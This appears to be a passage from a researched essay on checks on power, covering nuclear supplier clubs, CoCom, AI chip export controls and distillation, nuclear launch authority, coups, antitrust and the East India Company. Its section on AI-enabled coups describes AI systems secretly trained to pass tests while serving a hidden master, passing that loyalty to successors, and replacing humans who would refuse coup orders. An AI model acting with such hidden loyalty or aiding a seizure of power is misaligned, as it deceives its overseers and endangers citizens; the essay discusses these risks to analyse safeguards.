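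For two decades inspectors went almost entirely to places that states had declared. Iraq, a member of the treaty, ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, partly at a complex that inspectors visited regularly. They discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Since 1997 the IAEA has asked members to sign an additional agreement giving inspectors access to undeclared sites, and most have, but it is voluntary.

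The right to nuclear energy creates a problem that better inspection cannot remove. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent of the useful isotope, uranium-235. Most reactors need about 4 per cent and a bomb about 90. But getting from 0.7 to 4 per cent takes about three-quarters of the work of getting to 90, because most of the unwanted material is gone by then. A plant that can fuel one large power station could make enough uranium for some twenty bombs a year. A state can therefore come close to a bomb without breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then withdraw from it with three months' notice.

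### The suppliers

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. India called the test a peaceful explosion, and it had not broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it had never signed it. The following year seven supplier countries began meeting in London to agree on stricter terms of sale. They included the Soviet Union and France, which did not join the treaty until 1992.

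These countries became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members keep a common list of reactors, fuel and specialised equipment, which they sell only if the buyer accepts IAEA inspection and promises not to make nuclear explosives. They are especially reluctant to sell plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. After the discoveries in Iraq, they added controls on machine tools and other goods that also have civilian uses. The group now has 48 members, which adopt rules by consensus, but each government issues its own export licences and no court can overrule its decisions.

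Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have bent its rules for friendly countries. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from the requirement to put all its nuclear plants under inspection, because it wanted closer relations with India. China went on building reactors in Pakistan after joining the group in 2004, arguing that an older contract covered them.

### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

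In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or even 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Cosmos' *Redlining the robots* remarks that early Cold War observers would have been surprised that so few states have the bomb. But this gap overstates what the club achieved. Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban, and such forecasts tended to count the countries that could build a bomb, many of which had no strong wish to.

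Several states did start programmes, or acquired weapons, and then gave them up.

| State | What it had | When it stopped | Likely main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Detailed plans for a bomb | 1960s | Cost, opposition at home, hope of American help in a war |
| South Korea | A secret programme and an order for a French plutonium plant | Mid-1970s | The United States threatened to reconsider its protection |
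| South Africa | Six bombs | 1989–91 | The end of a regional war and the approaching end of white rule |
| Argentina and Brazil | Enrichment plants outside the treaty | Around 1990 | Civilian governments and better relations with each other |
| Ukraine | About 1,900 Soviet long-range warheads, which Moscow could still control | 1994–96 | Pressure, money and promises to respect its borders |
| Libya | Centrifuge parts and a bomb design | 2003 | Sanctions, exposure and fear of attack |

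Refusal to supply nuclear technology was seldom the main reason states did not build nuclear weapons. It mattered in South Korea, where France cancelled a reprocessing plant under American pressure, but the threat to South Korea's alliance with the United States probably mattered more. South Africa built its bombs despite embargoes. Germany, Japan and the Netherlands have no bombs even though they can all enrich uranium. American security guarantees explain this better than a lack of technology, because they reduce a state's desire for a bomb, while supplier clubs can only make one harder to build.

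We also can't measure the treaty's effect by comparing members with non-members. Suppose that 10 states in 100 want a bomb, 4 of them join the treaty and 6 stay out, and half of each group succeed. The other 90 states all join. Then 2 of the 94 members get the bomb (about 2 per cent), compared with 3 of the 6 non-members (50 per cent). The treaty would look very effective even though we assumed that it stopped nobody.

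Technical difficulty also protects the world, though less than it once did, and mostly at the stage of producing plutonium or enriched uranium. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no access to secrets to design a bomb, and they produced a workable design in under three years, but they could not have made the material at a desk. A supplier club can make producing it slower and more expensive, and the delay matters because governments change their minds. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a government loses interest in the bomb, a ten-year delay gives about a 40 per cent chance that it never builds one.

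### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He went home in 1975 with designs for its centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that do the enriching. He also had a good knowledge of the firms that made the parts, and Pakistan then bought from many of them. Some parts were not on any control list, and the buyers could order others unfinished.

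By the late 1980s Khan was selling as well as buying. His customers over the years included Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya ordered a bomb design and equipment for about 10,000 centrifuges. Middlemen in Dubai handled the orders, while a factory in Malaysia and workshops in Turkey and South Africa made many of the parts. In October 2003 American and British intelligence arranged for a ship carrying Malaysian-made parts to Libya to be diverted to Italy and searched. Libya renounced its programme in December, and Khan confessed on television two months later.

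The Khan network showed that a club's former target can become a supplier, and that a country outside the club can make the parts without knowing what they are for. The incentives that restrain a member state do not restrain a smuggler. He expects to suffer little of the harm, so d is close to zero and he sells regardless of what other suppliers do. In 2004 the UN Security Council required all states, not only members of the suppliers' group, to control such exports. But buying a programme has its limits. After spending years and perhaps $100 million, Libya had only a few small sets of centrifuges running.

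### CoCom and the price of loyalty

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was a harder test of a supplier club because its members gave up ordinary trade. The United States and its Western European allies set it up in 1949 to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc, and Japan joined in 1952. Members agreed on lists of arms, nuclear goods and civilian products with military uses. A government that wanted to sell a listed product needed the consent of all the others. Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* traces today's chip restrictions to CoCom's controls on computers.

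CoCom's members cooperated best on weapons, and less well when the goods were valuable and they disagreed about the danger. In 1957 Britain stopped applying a stricter list to China than to the Soviet Union, and others followed. In 1982 President Reagan, acting outside CoCom, tried to stop European firms that used American technology from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. The British, French, Italian and West German governments all resisted, and Reagan gave way within five months.

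The best-known breach of CoCom's controls came to light in 1987. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines for making quieter submarine propellers. *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, published by the American diplomats' association AFSA, puts the sale at $17 million and argues that a $30 billion estimate of the damage rested mainly on hyperbole. Soviet submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived. AFSA also blames CoCom's weakness on its being non-binding, but a binding treaty alone would not have stopped the Toshiba sale, because the company had already broken Japanese law by describing the machines as simpler ones. Better enforcement in Japan might have stopped it.

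The Soviet Union remained years behind in computers, though central planning was probably at least as much to blame as CoCom. The committee dissolved in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. It had served as a template for other clubs, according to *Revising export control lists* (2018), but its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, included Russia and gave no member a veto over another's sales. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, argues that including Russia gave it more access to Western technology.

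### Advanced chips in late 2026

AI training chips look ideal for a supplier club. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones, a Taiwanese company manufactures them, and only one firm, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest features. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of both advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Its rules also cover many products made abroad with American technology.

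American policy has shifted. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have sorted all countries into tiers. The next administration declined to enforce it. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then made it easier to get a licence to sell China some powerful but older chips. The conditions in the Federal Register allow China up to half as many of a given chip as American customers receive, a generous allowance for a country in the lower tier.

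In November 2026 BIS tightened the rules again, mainly to deal with Chinese companies that use chips without importing them, for example by renting computing power in a Malaysian data centre and training a model there over the internet. BIS (2026) says the new rule brings such remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on.

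Some Nvidia chips have certainly been diverted. In May 2025 the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of this. But on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled", according to ChinaTechNews' *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

The number of restricted chips that have reached China is uncertain. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, that is more than a million chips. Part of the evidence is that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records sending. China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it ships them, so the gap is goods that travelled through other countries.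 Many are ordinary servers, which are legal, but those shipped from Malaysia and Indonesia cost around $400,000 each on average, a typical price for an AI server.

Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, this would be about 220,000 chips, or a third of a gigawatt. The public figures are therefore evidence of large-scale smuggling, but they account for only about a fifth of the total estimate. The rest depends on other years and on private data that their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells.

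The allies are divided much as they were over the Soviet pipeline. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would give the allies 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with America's (EconoTimes, *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access*, 2026). If they did not, the United States would impose its own restrictions. The bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers. The Dutch trade minister said that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). ASML expects about a fifth of this year's sales to come from China. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden support the Dutch position, and the EU's trade commissioner said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" (Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control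 bill*, 2026, citing Politico for both points).

The Dutch cooperate in part. They already withhold ASML's most advanced machines from China, and in June their minister signed Pax Silica, an American-led pact on chip supply chains, on the same visit during which he lobbied against the bill (Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). The dispute is over older machines, which bring in more Chinese revenue and which a Japanese competitor also makes. In the terms used above, s is larger and p smaller, so a government that also fears China less than Washington does has little reason to refuse to sell them. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can export controls win a new cold war* calls for a new CoCom, arguing that American controls alone will not be enough. But CoCom's members traded little with the Soviet Union, whereas China is one of their largest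 markets.

### Distillation

Even with a perfect ban on chips, China could still benefit from American technology through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages and used these to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The American model did the computationally demanding reasoning once, and the researchers could reuse the results as often as they liked.

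A US official told Reuters that the American government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The more than 300 documents Reuters reviewed show that the practice is widespread, but not how much of the progress it explains. The Shanghai example is modest because the researchers were improving a model that Alibaba had already trained at much greater expense. Distillation also cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it still requires chips. Settling the dispute would require knowing how much worse comparable Chinese models would be without American outputs, which nobody outside the companies can test.

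Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique. It is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American developers, in turn, now build products on Chinese models.

A supplier club would find AI models' answers much harder to control than centrifuges. A hundred thousand answers of a thousand words each fit on a cheap memory stick, and a single request for a worked solution looks the same from a student as from someone collecting training data. Companies can look for suspicious patterns across accounts, but they can't stop selling answers, because answers are their product.

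### The objection from those outside

Countries in the lower tier object that the arrangement is unfair. Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to India's prime minister, called the nuclear version "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. The five recognised powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament, yet more than half a century later all five still have nuclear weapons and are modernising them. The world total has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, but the two tiers remain. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear power has joined it.

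States that gave up weapons also have reason to feel cheated. Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders but invaded in 2014 and 2022. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, was overthrown and killed in 2011 after NATO intervened in a revolt against him. North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their own bombs.

Defenders of the club reply that its lower tier would suffer most if the technology spread. If C gets the missile, its neighbours D and E will want it too, and C may end up less safe than when none of them had it. Waltz would dispute this, but many governments seem to agree with the defenders. Latin American states agreed to keep their region free of nuclear weapons in 1967, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, and states in Africa, the South Pacific, South-East Asia and Central Asia later did the same. They were worried mainly about each other, but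 also about the great powers.

That reply explains why C should want D and E to abstain, but not why A should keep its own missile. It is weakest for a state whose enemy belongs to the upper tier. India, for example, had lost a war to China in 1962, two years before China tested a bomb, and no promise by India's other neighbours could have removed the danger from China.

The objection is even stronger for AI chips. A country can have nuclear power without nuclear bombs, but medicine, industry and armies all use the same chips. Under the November rule, American companies can often receive advanced chips in Malaysia or Brazil without a licence, while local companies need one. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, quotes a researcher who accuses Washington of placing its authority above other countries' sovereignty. China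 has an obvious interest in that argument, but the Dutch government has made a similar one.

Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* notes that Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in 2023 that the IAEA was a precedent for regulating technology. The IAEA's inspectors can enter most countries because those countries accepted a bargain that included help with nuclear energy and a promise of disarmament. The chip controls offer China nothing comparable in return for staying behind.

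## Dividing control inside a single state

A supplier club can influence which countries get a weapon, but not who controls it within them. If a country has a missile, its neighbours fear its government, and its own citizens have reason to fear whoever gives that government's orders. Many constitutions address the danger to citizens by dividing control among officials who can refuse to cooperate with one another.

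### Madison's argument

The best-known case for doing so appeared in a New York newspaper in February 1788, while the state was deciding whether to accept the proposed American constitution. Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 51*, thought that written limits would not restrain officials unless other officials enforced them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Officials are not angels, and some will try to take more power than the law gives them.
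2. Elections are the main control on them, but experience shows that a government also needs "auxiliary precautions".
3. Each branch should have the legal means to resist the others, and its members should depend on the others as little as possible for their jobs and pay.
4. Those members should also have a personal motive to resist, because their own standing rises and falls with their branch's authority.
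5. An official who overreaches will therefore meet resistance from other ambitious officials.

Like Waltz's theory of coalitions, Madison's theory does not require anyone to be good. But Waltz expected states to balance one another without a plan, while Madison thought somebody had to design the balance because the branches of government are not naturally equal. He expected the legislature to be the strongest, so he wanted to split it into two houses and strengthen the executive. Dividing power between the federal government and the states would add what he called a "double security".

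Step 4 has weakened the most over time. The constitution's framers did not plan for national parties, and a senator today may gain more from the success of a president of the same party than from the Senate's authority.

The argument also works only if using power requires the cooperation of many people, a premise Madison left unstated. A court has no army, so its ruling restrains a president only if enough officials, police officers and soldiers would refuse to help the president defy it. In 1788 nobody could govern a country without thousands of such people, so Madison hardly needed to state the premise.

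### Civilian control of the bomb

President Truman had little to do with the order to bomb Hiroshima. Knight-Boyle (2025) shows in *All the King's Weapons* that the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff approved it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described Truman's part as "noninterference". On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that another bomb would be ready in about a week. Truman had told his cabinet that he did not like killing "all those kids", and the chief of staff replied to Groves that nobody was to use the bomb on Japan without the president's express authority.

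The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 divided control much more widely. It took the research, production and custody of nuclear weapons away from the army and gave them to a commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The commission could hand weapons to the armed forces only if the president directed it to. The act also set up a joint committee of both houses of Congress and required the commission to keep it fully informed.

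The military disliked this arrangement, especially after the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in June 1948. James Forrestal, the defence secretary, thought an atomic war was coming and wanted the armed forces to hold the bombs. Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. The bombs had no locks at the time, so anyone who held one could set it off. That September the National Security Council made it policy that the president would decide whether to use atomic weapons.

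Civilian custody did not last. Truman released nine bombs to the Air Force in 1951, during the Korean War, and by the early 1960s the military held most of the stockpile. But Congress's joint committee still had some influence. In 1960 its members toured NATO bases and found allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs, with little more than a lone American sentry to stop a pilot from taking off. Their report helped persuade President Kennedy to fit such weapons with coded locks, which did part of the civilian custodians' former job. Congress also restricted training after accidents in Spain and Greenland, according to Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, and the Air Force is no longer allowed to fly training missions with real nuclear weapons. Congress had months to act in these cases.

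### The president's sole authority

The table shows how the United States divides the main decisions about its land-based nuclear missiles today.

| Decision | Who takes part | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Building the missiles | The president, the military and Congress | Congress, by refusing the money |
| Preparing strike options | The president, the defence secretary, planners and military lawyers | The president; lawyers can object to an unlawful option |
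| Firing without an order | At least two crews of two officers, who would also need codes that arrive with the order | Any officer whose help the others need |
| Ordering a launch | The president | Nobody, unless officers judge the order illegal |
| Carrying out the order | Five crews of two officers for each 50 missiles | Four of the five crews |

Requiring two officers to act together protects against an officer who wants to fire without an order, but it gives little protection against a bad order. Both officers in a crew must turn their keys to "vote" for a launch, but only two of the five crews need to vote for it. Suppose each officer had a 30 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. About half the crews would fail to vote, but the missiles would still be launched about 80 per cent of the time.

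According to Knight-Boyle, Truman took the decision for himself to prevent nuclear attacks, but later governments defended sole authority because it allowed a quick response. The need for speed at first led to delegation. In 1956 President Eisenhower gave air defence forces advance permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States, and in 1959 he let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they could not reach him in time. Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned in 1961 that a subordinate "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Until 1968, standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack.

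Better warning systems and communications later let presidents take this authority back, and the last known permission of this kind ended in 1992. A government can respond quickly if many commanders may each act alone or if one person decides for everyone, but responding quickly is much harder if several people have to agree.

A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. After allowing for detection and launch, some analysts give the president less than ten minutes to decide, according to the Congressional Research Service. If a launch needed the consent of three officials, and each had a 90 per cent chance of being alive and reachable, all three would be available only 73 per cent of the time. An enemy might then see about a one in four chance of destroying the land-based missiles before anyone could fire them.

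This is a good argument for letting one person order a quick retaliation, but it does not cover every launch. American submarines would survive a surprise attack, so the president can wait and retaliate later. If the United States is considering using nuclear weapons first, there may be no incoming missiles and the president may have hours or days to consult others, but still needs nobody's consent.

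Several bills now before Congress would restrict the first use of nuclear weapons. Under the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, the president could not order a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Another bill would only require the defence secretary to inform Congress before any nuclear strike the president ordered without a declaration of war. Polling suggests that 61 per cent of Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, but Dumbacher thinks such legislation is unlikely to pass. One objection comes from allies without nuclear weapons, some of which rely on an American threat to use them against an overwhelming conventional attack. That threat would be less credible if it depended on a vote in Congress.

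For now, the last check is an officer who refuses the order. American officers must obey legal orders and disobey illegal ones, but a missile crew underground would have no way of knowing why an order had come, so only senior officers at the command centre would know enough to object. Robert Kehler, a former commander of American nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that if a president ordered a strike for no apparent reason, he would ask for more information rather than just say no. Greg Weaver, a former official on the military's Joint Staff, worries more about a president who behaves erratically during a war, when a nuclear strike is easier to justify legally.

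Senior officials have twice tried to add a check of their own. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Nixon's behaviour, told officers to bring any launch order to him or to the secretary of state. General Mark Milley, the country's top military officer, made a similar request around the end of President Trump's first term. Officers had no duty to follow either instruction, and neither man had the legal power to stop a launch.

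In Madison's terms, Congress has a motive to restrain the president but no means of doing so in ten minutes. The officers who would carry out a nuclear strike have the means, but the law, their training and their careers encourage them to obey. No president since 1945 has ordered a strike, so nobody knows how many officers would refuse.

### Deudney's two dangers

The political scientist Daniel Deudney has a theory, rooted in an old tradition of thought about republics, that helps explain why fear of foreign enemies tends to concentrate power at home. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he argues that people are secure only if they avoid both anarchy, in which nothing restrains their neighbours, and hierarchy, in which nothing restrains their ruler. He calls the alternative negarchy, an order that rests on mutual restraints.

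Inoguchi (2008), reviewing Deudney's *Bounding Power*, explains that these restraints can come from circumstances, such as a mountain range or a lack of advanced weapons, but that people may otherwise have to create them. New technology can remove the natural ones. An ocean was a good defence against sailing ships but is little help against missiles, so Deudney thinks people must now build restraints over a much larger area.

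The two dangers can also make each other worse. Qin's rulers tightened their hold on their subjects partly to survive among hostile neighbours. Because of Soviet missiles, the United States let one person decide whether to wage nuclear war. Britain could rely on the sea and a navy, so it had less need of a large army that a king might have turned on Parliament. If this is right, measures that reduce the danger from abroad can strengthen checks at home. For example, an agreement to give up the land-based missiles that are vulnerable to a first strike would remove the main reason for deciding within ten minutes whether to launch.

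Deudney regards the founding of the United States as the high point of this tradition, because the states escaped anarchy among themselves without submitting to an unrestrained ruler. He concludes that the world now needs a government of mutual restraints. Inoguchi admires the book but objects that it neglects similar ideas from outside the West and does not explain how to reach such a government without too much violence or too rigid a hierarchy. The American example is also less reassuring than Deudney's use of it suggests, since the union broke down in 1861 and at least 600,000 people died in the war that followed.

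### Coups that need few people

Madison left unstated the premise that soldiers can refuse orders, and such refusals have helped stop coups in recent memory. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building for them. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Members climbed over the fence to get in, 190 of them voted to end martial law, and Yoon complied within hours. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the members out, but his men did not do it. The assembly had the legal means and the motive to resist, as Madison wanted, but its vote might have come too late if the soldiers had been more obedient.

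In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the soldiers and officials who might refuse. Suppose a coup needs 200 people and each is 98 per cent likely to go along with it. The chance that nobody refuses is about 2 per cent. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance is about 82 per cent. Real plotters choose people they trust, and a few refusals need not stop them, but one person who warns the authorities may.

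Davidson and his co-authors identify three risk factors. The most straightforward is that a head of government could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that person. They propose that governments and developers require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and that no single official should control the systems an army depends on. But the law is often in dispute during a coup. Yoon maintained that he had acted within his powers, and an AI system would have had to judge that claim within minutes. An army would also hesitate to buy weapons that might refuse a lawful order in a war.

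Another risk is secret loyalty. Someone at an AI company, or a foreign spy, could train a system to behave normally in tests but later serve a hidden master. If that system helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Davidson and his co-authors recommend audits, strong security against tampering by insiders, and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers.

The last of these works much like dividing the missile among several states. If each supplier has a 2 per cent chance of being compromised, an army that relies on one faces a 2 per cent risk that all its systems are disloyal. With three independent suppliers, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to nearly 6 per cent, but the chance that all three are falls below one in 100,000. Using several suppliers helps only if the loyal systems resist the disloyal ones. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide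 by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading the other forces not to intervene. Suppliers that train their models on one another's outputs may also be less independent than they look.

The third risk factor is exclusive access. If only a few people could use an AI system far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons, they might gain enough power to stage a coup before others understood what was happening. Davidson and his co-authors propose sharing the best systems with several parties, including those responsible for oversight, and telling them what the systems can do. A legislature could then use AI of similar quality to check the executive. But every additional user might misuse or leak a dangerous capability, so this safeguard against domination may make deliberate destruction more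 likely.

80,000 Hours describes forces that might keep power spread out without any of these measures. Competition could give many people access to good models, and developers that fall behind could catch up. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Armies still consist mostly of people, so a fully automated coup is a future danger, though how far off is uncertain. But 80,000 Hours also warns that people in authority could remove safeguards that became inconvenient.

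The safeguards could also help someone seize power. An online commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* suggested that leaders might cite coup prevention as a reason to put their own allies in charge of AI laboratories. Madison's third step, that the people who do the checking should not owe their jobs to those they check, partly addresses this risk. A president who can appoint and dismiss every auditor is not restrained by them and can use them for his or her own ends.

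### Treating AI as a power of its own

Davidson and his co-authors focus mainly on people who use AI to take power. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating some AI systems as holders of power themselves. Such systems already screen job applicants, decide on loans and choose what news people see, often with little human involvement. Existing law treats them as products, platforms or infrastructure. The European Union's AI Act, for example, classifies systems largely by their use, so scrutiny tends to come after developers have made the most important choices.

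Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would treat AI as a fourth "societal actor", alongside the people, the state and enterprises. They want regulators to track how five kinds of power move among these actors: economic power, physical power, official power, power over what people know, and power over the stories they believe. If one actor gained too much power, institutions would strengthen the others. Calling AI an actor describes what AI systems do in society and does not imply that they are conscious or deserve legal personhood. The proposal assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy, so it offers little guidance for China.

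Madison's branches could check one another because each had "a will of its own". An AI system with a secret loyalty has no will of its own in this sense, because it acts for its master. Counting it as a separate power would mean counting its master twice, and might make the master harder to hold responsible. Treating an AI system as a separate power makes more sense if it comes to pursue goals that nobody gave it, because checks on its owner would then not be enough.

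Outsiders may be unable to tell which of these situations they are in, because a secretly loyal system would pass the same tests as a safe one. Requiring people from separate institutions to approve an AI system's most serious actions would help in either case. But approval takes time, and a government that feared a faster enemy would be tempted to do without it, as American governments did with nuclear weapons.

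## Competing companies and their power against governments

An army can protect itself against a disloyal supplier by buying from several, but only if several exist. Companies often find it more profitable to buy their rivals, or agree on prices with them, than to compete. Antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, limits both practices. It applies Madison's idea to markets, since customers who can buy elsewhere do not have to trust any one seller.

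### Antitrust and countervailing power

The Sherman Act of 1890 is the main American antitrust law. Its first section bans agreements that restrain trade, such as price-fixing between competitors. The second bans companies from gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting rivals out, though a company that wins the whole market with a better product has done nothing illegal. Courts can forbid particular practices or break up a company. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld the division of Standard Oil into 34 companies.

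The economist John Kenneth Galbraith thought that competition was only part of what restrained large companies. In *American Capitalism* (1952), he observed that a handful of firms dominated many industries and that antitrust had done little to change this. He argued that the businesses and workers these firms bargained with often had enough power to hold them in check, which he called countervailing power. The retailer Sears, Roebuck bought so many tyres from Goodyear that it paid roughly a third less than the usual price. Steelworkers formed a huge union to bargain with their few huge employers. Where the weaker side could not organise by itself, Galbraith wanted the state to help, as it had when it protected unions in the 1930s.

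Another economist, George Stigler, objected that a strong buyer and a strong seller may share the profits, since nothing obliges the buyer to pass its savings on to consumers. Galbraith admitted that countervailing power weakens when demand exceeds supply, because a seller with plenty of customers doesn't need any particular one.

Antitrust does little for people who are affected by a sale but have no part in it. Suppose a lock against accidental launch adds $10 million to the price of a missile. The lock is worth $4 million to the army that buys the missile and $30 million to the people who live near the base. It is worth far more than it costs, but a manufacturer that includes it will lose the contract to one that leaves it out. A monopolist could afford the lock but would have no more reason to fit it. Countervailing power can help only if somebody powerful bargains for the people at risk,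 such as a buyer that cares about them or an insurer that would have to compensate them.

*AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) argues that AI researchers can influence their employers because their skills are scarce. In 2018, Google staff pressed the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a military AI programme, and Google did not renew the contract. Reis sees signs that such resistance has weakened since. Researchers will also have less bargaining power if AI takes over more of their work.

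### The decree that opened AT&T's patents

Antitrust authorities can force a company to share its technology. In the 1950s AT&T controlled 98 per cent of America's long-distance telephone facilities and 85 per cent of the local ones. The companies that ran them bought all their equipment from AT&T's manufacturer, Western Electric, which relied on inventions from AT&T's laboratory, Bell Labs. People called the group the Bell System.

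In January 1949 the US government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. The Defense Department helped AT&T, because Bell Labs had developed radar during the Second World War and the Bell System ran Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The case made no progress for part of the Korean War. The attorney general later invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury", and the defence secretary wrote that losing Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation".

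The settlement, a court decree of January 1956, left AT&T intact but required it to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who asked, and to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured the effect of the free licences by counting how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. Inventors who build on an earlier patent have to cite it even if they pay nothing to use it. To estimate how many citations Bell's patents would have received without the free licences, the economists compared 4,533 Bell patents from before the suit with 70,180 patents owned by others. They matched each Bell patent with patents from the same year and field that had the same number of citations before the suit.

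From 1949 to 1954 the two groups received new citations at almost the same rate. Bell's pulled ahead in 1955, the year after AT&T had offered to license its patents. The gap closed around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired. In the first five years the increase was 17 per cent, or about 1,000 citations. Start-ups and individual inventors made most of the additional citations. The citations they made rose by 32 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for large, old companies.

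The researchers found no increase in telephone equipment, the industry the suit was about. A rival could now use Bell's inventions to make a telephone, but Bell's operating companies would not connect it to their network. All of the increase came from industries in which AT&T sold nothing, and 58 per cent of the patents applied mainly to those industries.

Citations are an imperfect measure, because patent examiners add some of them and many inventions never become patents. The timing makes it unlikely that Bell's patents became more popular after 1954 for a reason unrelated to the decree, and companies that gained nothing from the decree did not start citing Bell more often.

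For most technologies this is a good result. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, credited the suit with helping to start the American semiconductor industry. But a dangerous technology would have spread the same way, mainly to small new firms, which are the hardest for a government to watch. Compulsory licensing is the opposite of a supplier club, because it reduces the owner's power by increasing the number of holders of the technology.

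AT&T kept its hold on the telephone network until a second suit led to its break-up in 1984, which the Defense Department also opposed. Reis draws on scholarship that would predict this, in which states tend to rely on powerful companies rather than constrain them because those companies strengthen them against other states.

### A company that governed

The English East India Company became a government in its own right. Queen Elizabeth I's charter of 1600 gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia, and later charters let it raise troops and make war. Competition led it to build up its army rather than restraining it, as it fought its French rival in the 1740s and 1750s by backing different Indian rulers. It defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757 and replaced him. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes from Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, which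 had at least 20 million people.

The East India Company's directors in London answered to its shareholders, and a letter to its officials in India took about six months to arrive. A famine in Bengal in 1769 and 1770 killed a large part of the population, and the company went on collecting taxes. The British state had reasons to leave the company alone, since the company paid it £400,000 a year and many members of Parliament owned company stock. The state's position changed in 1772, when the company ran short of money and asked for a loan.

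| Year | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| 1773 | Lent the company £1.4 million, named a governor-general and council for Bengal, and made the directors show ministers their correspondence about governing India |
| 1784 | Set up a Board of Control, through which ministers could direct the company's political and military decisions |
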